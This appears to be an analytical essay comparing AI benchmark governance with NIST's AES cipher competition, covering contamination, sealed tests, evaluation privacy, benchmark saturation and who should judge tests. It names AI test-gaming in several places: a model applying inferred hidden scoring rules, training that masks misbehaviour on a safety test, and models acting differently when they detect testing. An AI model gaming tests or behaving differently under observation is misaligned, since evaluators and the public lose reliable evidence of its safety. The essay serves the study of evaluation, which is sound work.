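| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items, HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaked items, OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Leaked items, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
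| Leaked items, GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's result on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17%, which is hardly a fair estimate of its arithmetic. But the strict matching rule probably misses some leaks. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, it counts only 6.1% of the items as leaked to ERNIE.

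Unlike the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, contamination can reorder the models, because it helps only those that have seen the items.

Developers can also train towards a test without using its items, for example by writing similar questions or guessing what the scoring program rewards. MaxxBench, a set of 89 familiar programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, is meant to expose this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, so this kind of training may not explain the whole drop.

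Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have learned scoring rules that are not in its instructions. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the scoring program checks. That could be a guess, since choral voices have fairly standard ranges. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the previous version, Kimi K3. Guesswork is also a much weaker explanation for why the model kept applying such a rule even after Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, had edited the task to contradict it.

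These are all tests of ability. Training towards a safety test can do more harm. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for misbehaviour, and the model misbehaved less on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Even a team that sincerely wants a safer model may get a good score without making the model much safer if it trains on the published examples of unsafe behaviour.

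Models can also sometimes tell that someone is testing them, and Anthropic notes that they may then behave differently.

### NIST's sealed tests

The main answer to contamination is a sealed test set, which the organisers keep from the developers whose models they test. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) says it wants to act as a neutral host for tests, to use data that nobody has released publicly, and to measure how well the best models perform. AITE works like this:

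1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot get, and a task to perform on it.
2. A model provider submits a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the data in an isolated environment, so that developers cannot use the data for training.
4. NIST publishes a leaderboard with the name of each model, the dataset, the task, the measure, the score and its uncertainty.

Data providers find out how well leading models handle their data, and model providers find out how their models compare with others under the same conditions. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement can ask to join. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, all of which give the model text and images and ask for a written answer:

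| Task | Purpose | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Helping to tune tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Checking variations in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | Spotting emergencies in images | 3,000 | A detection cost function |

None of these tests measures AI safety. The third tests how well a model helps emergency services respond to events, and a model could do that perfectly and still help a criminal who asked.

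The programme is also very new. It started with these three tests and results from a single open-source model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, some using government data that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish. It has set no dates for the phases because their timing will depend on its capacity and on how many people take part.

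With AITE, NIST publishes a plan for each test but keeps the data to itself. This is almost the reverse of what it did with AES, when it made the designs, attacks and comments public before deciding. Both policies are consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the method is public and only what would lose its value if people knew it is secret. AES users keep their own keys secret, whereas NIST has to protect the test data for everyone who relies on an AITE score.

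AITE also has no contest between benchmarks. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects them to have. It will take models in the order they arrive. A rival team has no opportunity to show that a proposed test is faulty or that its own would be better, and it could not examine the proposed test properly because the data are sealed.

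### Who checks a test that outsiders cannot see?

Sealing a benchmark protects its scores from contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes. If the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had sealed it from the start, FutureHouse could not have checked its answers, and the organisers would have had to find the wrong ones themselves.

The organisers could let a few trusted experts inspect the items in private. The US government arranged a similar review of the SKIPJACK cipher but won over few critics, who still had to take the reviewers' word for it. People who rely on a sealed benchmark have to place the same kind of trust in others, though the secrecy is better justified.

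In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) find the case for public scrutiny compelling but think evaluators can earn trust without exposing the tests. An official body could accredit evaluators who meet a quality threshold. Evaluations that involve national security could stay private while others are more open. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Accreditation may show that evaluators are competent, but their answer keys could still contain errors.

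Sealing a benchmark can also fail in practice. Companies usually keep their models on their own servers, so an outside evaluator has to send the questions there, where the developer could see them. Some companies offer not to store what certain customers send, but an evaluator has no clear way to confirm this. ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore has a fully private set of questions and a "semi-private" set for models available only through a company's servers. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

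Developers have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

Similarly, let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs to know from the evaluator. If these overlap too, the problem is mutual:

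*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

An evaluator who suspects contamination needs to know what was in the training data, but the company may want to hide that from competitors and from people who might sue over copyright. The company may also want to watch the evaluation to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but then it would see the test items.

The companies usually get their way now because participation is voluntary and they can withdraw. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law requiring outside evaluation could reverse the imbalance and put the security of the models at risk.

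People have tried or proposed several compromises:

| Approach | What it protects | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method, hide the items (AITE) | The items | Outsiders cannot look for wrong answers |
| Publish some of the items | The rest of the items | Developers can train on the public part |
| Use a trusted intermediary who sees both sides' information | The items and the model | Both sides have to trust the intermediary and give up some control |
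| Use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it | So far, only the model | The existing proposals let the model's owner see the whole audit |
| Run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip | The items and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | An early prototype revealed the model's architecture and could run only benchmarks |

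NIST comes close to being a trusted intermediary in AITE, since it receives data from one party and models from another. But a company's most advanced model may be very valuable, and the company may refuse to let it leave its own servers. Bucknall and colleagues know of no existing cryptographic work that would let an evaluator confirm that a company isn't recording the questions it receives.

If the organisers release a random sample of the items and hide the rest, an audit of the public items gives an estimate of the error rate in the hidden ones, an advantage the table leaves out. A model that does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones has probably trained on the public ones. AILuminate could in principle allow these checks, but only if its public and secret prompts were alike.

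Even the method may reveal too much. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the cars pollute more at all other times. An AI company hardly needs such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

For this reason, evaluators may sometimes want to hide the scoring measure as well. If the developer of a filter for harmful messages knows that the score depends only on the share it catches, they can get a perfect score by making it block everything. Secrecy would make this harder, but so would a measure that also counted the harmless messages the filter blocked. Hiding the measure would also give up the protection against suspicions of favouritism that NIST gained by publishing its AES criteria in advance.

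### How long a test lasts

Benchmarks can stop being useful through saturation as well as contamination. Saturation occurs when the leading models have improved so much that they all score too high for the test to distinguish them. Sealing the items can't prevent saturation or even make it easy to recognise, since a score of 95% could mean either that the model is very good or that it has seen the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, raised the second possibility with Axios in July 2026 and called the situation "a crisis in benchmarking". Cisco had built its own private benchmark because it found no good way to measure its new security models.

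AES has been in use for 25 years without a practical break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had a very different experience with its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into.

| Range | What the model attacks | First solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours | April 2026, by Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
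| Cooling Tower | A simulated site with industrial control systems | By May 2026, by a newer version of the same model | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured company network with no deliberate way in | By December 2026, by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs, and 12 of 12 |

After the first range was beaten, AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish the strongest models. It built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

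The models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so they can't have memorised it. But the conditions helped them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. There were also no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Zero Energy was still useful. It separated the two Astra models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, and AISI could still compare the successful models by time and cost. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and a test of dangerous abilities is supposed to provide that kind of conclusion. The range can still show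 whether another company's model has reached the same level, but pass or fail results can no longer show how much further the next model has gone.

AISI published its report on Zero Energy eight months after its report on the first range. In the AES competition, the public review of the original fifteen ciphers took about as long, and NIST needed another year and a half to choose Rijndael.

AISI's estimates give some idea of what a slow selection would produce. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need. If that rate continued through a three-year selection, the length would grow by a factor of:

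2<sup>36/4.7</sup> ≈ 200

A task suited to the best models at the start would be about 200 times too short by the end. Even with the slower doubling time of eight months that AISI estimated in November 2025, the factor would be about 23. AISI says that its trend is not a forecast, and the trend relies on few models and few long tasks. But so far it has been too low, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better.

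AISI's set of shorter tasks shows how quickly this happens. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, or 45 times as long, so at a doubling every 4.7 months, models should have needed about 26 months to reach it. By May 2026, eight months later, the newest models were succeeding at nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI could still estimate their progress only because it limited how much text they could process in each attempt. Without the limit, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate an estimate.

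A three-year competition to choose a fixed set of hacking tasks would probably end with tasks that were already too easy for the leading models. Cyber skills may be an extreme case, and a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests could stay useful longer.

The best reply is that a testing method can remain useful after its individual test items stop being useful. The organisers could choose a way of writing, sealing and scoring tests, then replace the tests as models improve. NIST intends to add harder tasks to all three AITE tests, and AISI has kept using simulated networks while making them harder to attack. MaxxBench takes less work because it alters existing tasks instead of starting again.

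New items still cost money, sometimes a lot. The founder of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built from serious software flaws that nobody had made public. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty, the number in CVE-Bench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. If the evaluator then tested a model on its developer's servers, the developer could record the whole test on its first use.

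A method can become outdated too. In April, AISI was still testing models on networks without defences. By December it had moved to secured networks and seen models defeat those as well. It says it wants future ranges to include active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. That would change what the test measures, so scores on the new ranges would not be directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

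## Who would choose, and should there be one standard?

Cryptographers accepted NIST's choice of Rijndael because they trusted NIST and the way it had made the decision, even though the choice rested on an overall judgement that nobody else could recalculate. It would be harder to find an equally trusted judge for benchmarks, because many of the organisations that know most about testing AI models also build them.

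### Why people trusted NIST's choice

NIST started with little trust. A 1987 law had made it responsible for the government's civilian encryption standards but told it to use NSA's technical advice. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how this arrangement favoured NSA. The agencies set up a working group with three members from each, and either side could take a dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, who were likely to favour national security. NSA's members overrode NIST's on a standard for digital signatures and on the key-recovery system that used SKIPJACK. NIST adopted that system even though 318 of the 320 public comments opposed it. Few outsiders knew that NIST's staff had also objected.

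Smid recalls that one of NIST's first steps towards AES was to ask NSA what it thought of an open process. NSA did not object, but its involvement could still have caused trouble. If NSA had entered a cipher and won, few people would have trusted the standard. If it had privately told NIST about a classified weakness in another team's cipher, NIST would have had to drop that cipher without explaining why.

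NSA did not enter the contest because it was advising NIST. Some outsiders had wanted it to enter, and Schneier's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* lists a document called "Why NSA Should Submit an AES Candidate". NSA did simulate how fast the five finalists would run in hardware. NIST released that study in May 2000 and later posted the hardware code NSA had written for each finalist, so other engineers could check the agency's work.

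NIST also worked to involve people outside the US government. Few academics attended its first workshop, so it held later meetings alongside academic conferences, including one in Rome. According to Kostyuk and Landau, only one of the fifteen candidates, HPC, had exclusively American designers. NIST then chose a Belgian cipher over three finalists submitted from the United States, which made it hard to accuse NIST of favouring American companies.

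The choice was consistent with NIST's own interests. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American trade, and American companies wanted encryption products they could sell everywhere. A cipher that foreign customers trusted would help those companies more than one designed by Americans.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with a backdoor

A few years later, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard that NSA had deliberately weakened. It generates the random-looking bits from which programs make encryption keys, using two fixed parameters, *P* and *Q*. Anyone who knows a certain mathematical relationship between *P* and *Q* can calculate the bits, and so the keys. Finding that relationship from *P* and *Q* alone is infeasible, but whoever chose them could have known it from the start.

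Kostyuk and Landau explain how NSA got Dual_EC_DRBG approved with little scrutiny. NSA first took it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where high membership fees kept most universities out, and to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which admits only national standards bodies. NIST then relied on their work. Cryptographers warned that the output was slightly biased and that the design might contain a backdoor. A NIST researcher who asked where the parameters came from learned that NSA had said not to discuss it. NIST looked for evidence that the design had been corrupted and found none, but it did not ask whether corruption was possible. It approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four recommended generators.

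The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, one of Twofish's designers, publicly described how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG could work, but NIST kept the standard. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) counts 73 certificates that NIST issued for products containing Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014. According to Reuters, RSA Security received $10 million from NSA and in return had its widely used toolkit choose this generator unless a programmer picked another. Hackers linked to the Chinese government reportedly changed the algorithm's parameters in Juniper's network equipment in 2012, which gave them their own backdoor.

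NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013, within days of press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed the generator from its recommendations the following April. It also asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The board's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), drew on a panel of experts in cryptography and computer security. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), the experts found that NIST had too little expertise of its own in some areas and trusted NSA too much.

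The advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and become able to assess NSA's advice and reject it. They also strongly encouraged open competitions where appropriate. Ronald Rivest, a member of the panel, wanted all communication between NIST and NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. In 2016 NIST adopted a rule that it would accept proposals only in writing and name any agency that had helped design a standard. NIST employed four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019.

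Public comment was not enough to stop Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders found and reported the problem, but NIST lacked the expertise or the independence to act on their reports. In the AES competition, NIST could rely on rival teams to analyse the candidates and make their results hard to ignore.

### CAESAR's rule against private lobbying

Bernstein tried to protect a later competition, CAESAR, by limiting how people could influence its judges. CAESAR ran from 2014 to 2019 and chose ciphers that both encrypt data and detect tampering. Under its rules, the committee would base its decisions on published analyses. Designers who disagreed with an analysis had to answer it promptly and publicly, and anyone who lobbied committee members privately could expect disqualification. Each team also had to explain how someone could hide a weakness in its cipher, and declare that it had not done so.

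Seventeen cryptographers served on the committee to the end, including both designers of Rijndael and Alex Biryukov, who had found the related-key attack on 256-bit AES. The committee cited other people's analyses and did not publish its own. Bernstein thought that experts would be less willing to serve if they had to defend every private hunch, such as a belief that an unbroken cipher had only a 60% chance of being secure. He wanted them to use such hunches because experts often sense danger before anyone finds an attack.

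As a result, outsiders could read the evidence but could not see how the members had weighed the risks that no published analysis covered. The rule also provided no way to identify a dishonest participant. Bernstein points out that a ban on NSA would not stop it from secretly hiring consultants who denied the connection.

### When developers help write the tests

AI developers have a different conflict of interest from the cipher designers. Each team in the AES competition wanted its own cipher to win, and everyone knew which cipher that was. Because an AI developer wants its models to score well, it may prefer a benchmark that someone else wrote if its models do better on it.

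One company can have several roles in a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. It had engineers select the 500 problems, reported its own models' scores on them, and later audited problems that its model o3 often failed. It then stopped reporting the scores and recommended another benchmark. The audit found real faults, which OpenAI published. But a company that looks for faults mainly in problems its model fails will find more errors that lower its score than errors that raise it. Alibaba's corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raise a similar concern, since Alibaba's own models were among those it tested.

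Excluding developers altogether would also do harm, because they have the models, the money and many of the people who can find such faults. NIST's arrangement with NSA suggests a partial answer, which is to let developers give evidence but not choose the winner. CAESAR's rule would also require them to give it in public. This works well for a benchmark with published items, but if the test is sealed, a developer cannot publish a detailed criticism of an item without spoiling it for future use, so the judge has to hear some evidence in private.

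Bernstein's worry about hidden consultants also applies to AI safety benchmarks. A developer could pay outside researchers to build or criticise a benchmark, and readers would know about the conflict of interest only if the researchers disclosed it.

### Who could be the judge?

| Possible judge | What it does now | What would make it a difficult choice |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of NIST | Tests leading models, writes voluntary guidance and coordinates US national security testing | It also promotes American AI and builds tests of its own |
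| The International Network | Develops shared evaluation methods and advises independent evaluators | It has no power over developers, and its members are governments with different interests |
| MLCommons | Builds and runs AILuminate | It would be judging its own benchmark against others, and AI companies take part in its work |
| Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety | Build benchmarks and award prizes, as in SafeBench | They depend on donors and cannot require anyone to use the winner |

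NIST has the most relevant experience. It has long measured AI systems in areas such as speech, computer vision and biometrics, whereas it had no cryptographers when it first looked for an encryption standard in 1973. NIST's CAISI also has agreements that few others could get. Slides NIST (2026) presented in March describe early access to models from leading laboratories and permission to probe their safeguards. Other agreements, with partners that include METR, RAND and Scale AI, give CAISI access to private benchmarks.

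The same slides list CAISI's aims, which include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China. CAISI has built a system that searches for ways to hijack AI agents, and it reports that Chinese models are much more vulnerable than American ones. That may well be true, but if CAISI chose a benchmark on which American models did best, foreign developers would have an obvious reason to distrust the choice. NIST's trade mission in the 1990s gave it a reason to choose a cipher that foreigners would accept. CAISI's mission could give it a similar reason if buyers abroad wanted credible tests, but it could also push CAISI towards tests that favour American products.

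NSA still has a role through a taskforce on national security testing, which CAISI chairs and which also includes the departments of energy, defence and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health. Its advice on tests of hacking ability could be valuable. Dual_EC_DRBG is a good reason to keep a record of that advice and to have people at CAISI who can reject it. Publishing the advice, as NIST did with NSA's hardware study, would be harder when the tests concern secret methods of attack.

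The International Network would be harder to accuse of favouring one country. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and has since changed its name and focused on the science of evaluation. But China is not a member, so the network would not represent all the countries that build leading models.

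NIST is already giving up control of one AI testing standard. NIST (2025) announced that it would write a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, revise it after public comment, and submit it to a standards organisation led by the private sector. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* explains that NIST would then have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation at ISO. This spreads control among many countries and companies. But NSA took Dual_EC_DRBG to ISO, among other places, to avoid academic scrutiny, so it matters that the public can comment on the draft before NIST submits it.

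### Who would have to use the winner?

AES became a Federal Information Processing Standard, which applies to US government systems outside national security. NIST could not force anyone else to use it. Smid notes that for many years even federal agencies could waive NIST's standards, and several had been slow to adopt DES. AES spread anyway, because companies wanted to sell to the government and because international bodies wrote it into standards for Wi-Fi and internet connections.

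Companies that adopted AES got strong encryption that worked with other people's products, whereas a developer that adopts a demanding safety benchmark may get only a bad score to publish. Voluntary adoption is therefore less likely to work for a shared benchmark than it was for a cipher, especially among the developers whose results buyers most need to see.

Most current guidance is voluntary, including NIST's draft on good practice for benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation. It requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Many different benchmarks could meet those conditions. A government could go further by requiring scores on a particular benchmark before it bought a model, as Taylor has proposed for CAISI's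 tests.

### Why NIST chose one cipher and no backup

Nechvatal and colleagues considered how many winners to choose before they compared the finalists. Some commenters wanted several ciphers in the standard, so that products would already contain another if someone broke one or claimed a patent on it. A set could also include a very secure cipher and a very fast one, so that users did not have to compromise.

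Other commenters replied that several ciphers would make products more expensive and complicated. Two devices can exchange encrypted data only if they share a cipher. If half of all devices used only Rijndael and the other half only Serpent, about half of all pairs would not share one, so manufacturers would have to include both. Each extra cipher would take up chip space that could have been used to make a single cipher faster, and would expose the manufacturer to another possible patent claim. Some also thought that choosing several would suggest NIST did not fully trust any of them.

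Naming a second cipher as a backup might have been a compromise. Products would not have had to include a "cold" backup, while a "hot" backup would have had to be in every product, ready for use. Vendors expected customers to demand even a cold backup, so it would have cost nearly as much as a second standard. NIST also could not know whether a future attack on Rijndael would work on the backup too.

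At the conference in New York, most attendees favored a single cipher in a show of hands. Some wanted a backup, but they could not agree on how it should work. Nechvatal and colleagues chose one cipher, mainly to ensure that products would work together and to limit vendors' costs and patent risks. They argued that the world would not depend entirely on AES, because many products would still contain Triple DES and other ciphers. NIST planned to review the standard every five years.

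### Do the same arguments apply to benchmarks?

| Argument in the AES competition | How it applies to benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Two devices need a common cipher | A model works the same whichever tests its developer ran, but buyers need common tests to compare models |
| Every extra cipher adds cost to every product | Every extra benchmark adds cost for each model tested, but not for each copy sold |
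| Several ciphers give protection if one fails | This matters more, because benchmarks often fail through contamination or saturation |
| Several ciphers can combine different strengths | This matters much more, because benchmarks can measure entirely different risks |
| Several winners suggest doubt about each of them | The doubt is justified, since few benchmarks have strong evidence of validity |

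The two arguments that settled the matter for NIST, interoperability and cost, are therefore much weaker for benchmarks. A laboratory can run both AgentDojo and a test of harmful answers. A contest between them would make little sense because they measure different things, just as a cipher and a digital signature scheme do different jobs.

Two tests of prompt injection could compete, but a laboratory might still learn more by running both. If their results disagreed, one test might be faulty, or the two might cover different attacks. A backup also makes more sense than it did for AES, because an organiser could keep a sealed, unused benchmark in reserve, safe from contamination. It might still become too easy before anyone needed it.

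Using several benchmarks for one risk creates another problem, because developers can choose which scores to publish. Suppose that an unsafe model has probability *p* of passing each of *k* tests by luck, and that the results are independent. The probability that it passes at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least one, and its developer could publish only the tests it passed. Requiring a model to pass all five would prevent this, but a safe model with a 90% chance on each would pass all of them only 59% of the time. Real test results are rarely independent, so the exact figures would differ. Someone still has to decide in advance which tests count and how to combine them, and developers have to report all the results.

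### Portfolios instead of a single winner

Later cryptographic competitions often chose several winners. According to Bernstein, eSTREAM received 34 ciphers and selected eight. It had asked for two types, one for fast software and one for hardware with little space or power. After F-FCSR was broken, the organisers could keep the other seven.

CAESAR reduced 56 submissions to six and organised them by use:

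| Use | Selected ciphers |
|---|---|
| Small devices with limited resources | Ascon (first choice), ACORN (second choice) |
| High speed on servers or special hardware | AEGIS-128 and OCB, in no order |
| Extra protection against certain programming mistakes | Deoxys-II (first choice), COLM (second choice) |

In January 2024, Bernstein reported that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of CAESAR's six selections, made nearly five years earlier. CAESAR's format suits benchmarks better than a single winner does. It would allow a first and second choice for prompt injection, for example, without making either compete against a test of biological knowledge. The second choice would serve as a backup, and people who could run only one test would know which to use.

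But the committee settled on these three uses only after the competition had begun. If a benchmark committee did the same, critics could accuse it of inventing a category for a favourite. NIST avoided that suspicion by publishing its AES criteria first.

A portfolio also makes it easier for a poor candidate to get in. Dual_EC_DRBG was several orders of magnitude slower than other generators and would have struggled to win a contest with a single winner. But NIST was approving four generators, so NSA only had to persuade it to include Dual_EC_DRBG as an option. SafeBench's eight prizes carried less risk because a prize did not make a benchmark part of a standard.

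### Letting each organisation build its own test

NIST's latest general advice on testing AI is for each organisation to design an assessment around its own goals, and it does not ask organisations to share a benchmark. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released as a draft on 7 August, sets out a four-stage method for doing this. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation puts its AI system through "Events" of its own choosing and a set of "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

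This is sensible for an organisation deciding whether to use a particular system. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records and a bank that wants to answer customers' questions face different dangers, and they may learn little about those dangers from a good score on a general benchmark. The framework also covers many types of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. NIST took comments until 6 October and asked in particular whether the framework was flexible enough.

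The outline for NIST's zero draft also avoids prescribing methods, because AI and the ways of testing it are changing fast. TechNet (2025), a trade group whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed that decision. Developers have technical reasons to prefer flexibility, but it also leaves them more control over how others judge their products.

In July 2026, the International Network published its own advice for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. Someone comparing models for general use might therefore choose a different test from someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks. The network also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily grade, and recommends checking a sample of the automatic scores against human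 judgements.

The network's advice does not cover tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, automated refusal tests, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. That excludes AgentDojo and many other safety benchmarks, although the network says some of the advice also applies to agents.

### The case for a common yardstick

If every organisation designs its own assessment, a buyer cannot tell whether one model resists attack better than another or merely faced easier attacks. Researchers cannot track progress if the tests keep changing. A developer can also follow the framework with an assessment that avoids its model's weaknesses. NIST describes shared concepts and terms as essential for making evaluation methods work together. They help, but two models can still face different tests under the same name.

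A common benchmark would also attract more scrutiny. NIST limited the AES finalists to five so that cryptanalysts could spend more time on each. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and few people have the time and skill to audit even one of them thoroughly. If everyone used the same few, auditors would know which ones to check, and each fault they corrected would improve many people's results. But developers would also concentrate on those few, and could train their models to score well on them.

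The International Network favours choice but also values comparison. It counts existing results reported by others as a point in a benchmark's favour. It says evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, although they may need different prompts to bring out each model's best performance.

NIST is planning a common test in one narrow area, tools that detect deepfakes in forensic evidence. It says forensic examiners have limited trust in the existing tools because of a lack of benchmarking and transparency. Its Guardians of Forensic Evidence programme aims to let examiners check the tools against a shared benchmark. Both sides in a court case would benefit from knowing a tool's error rate.

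An organisation can use a common benchmark alongside its own assessment. The hospital and the bank could both include the same prompt injection test among their TEVV-Athlon events, then add their own tests. They could compare results on the shared test as long as they used the same version, attacks and scoring.
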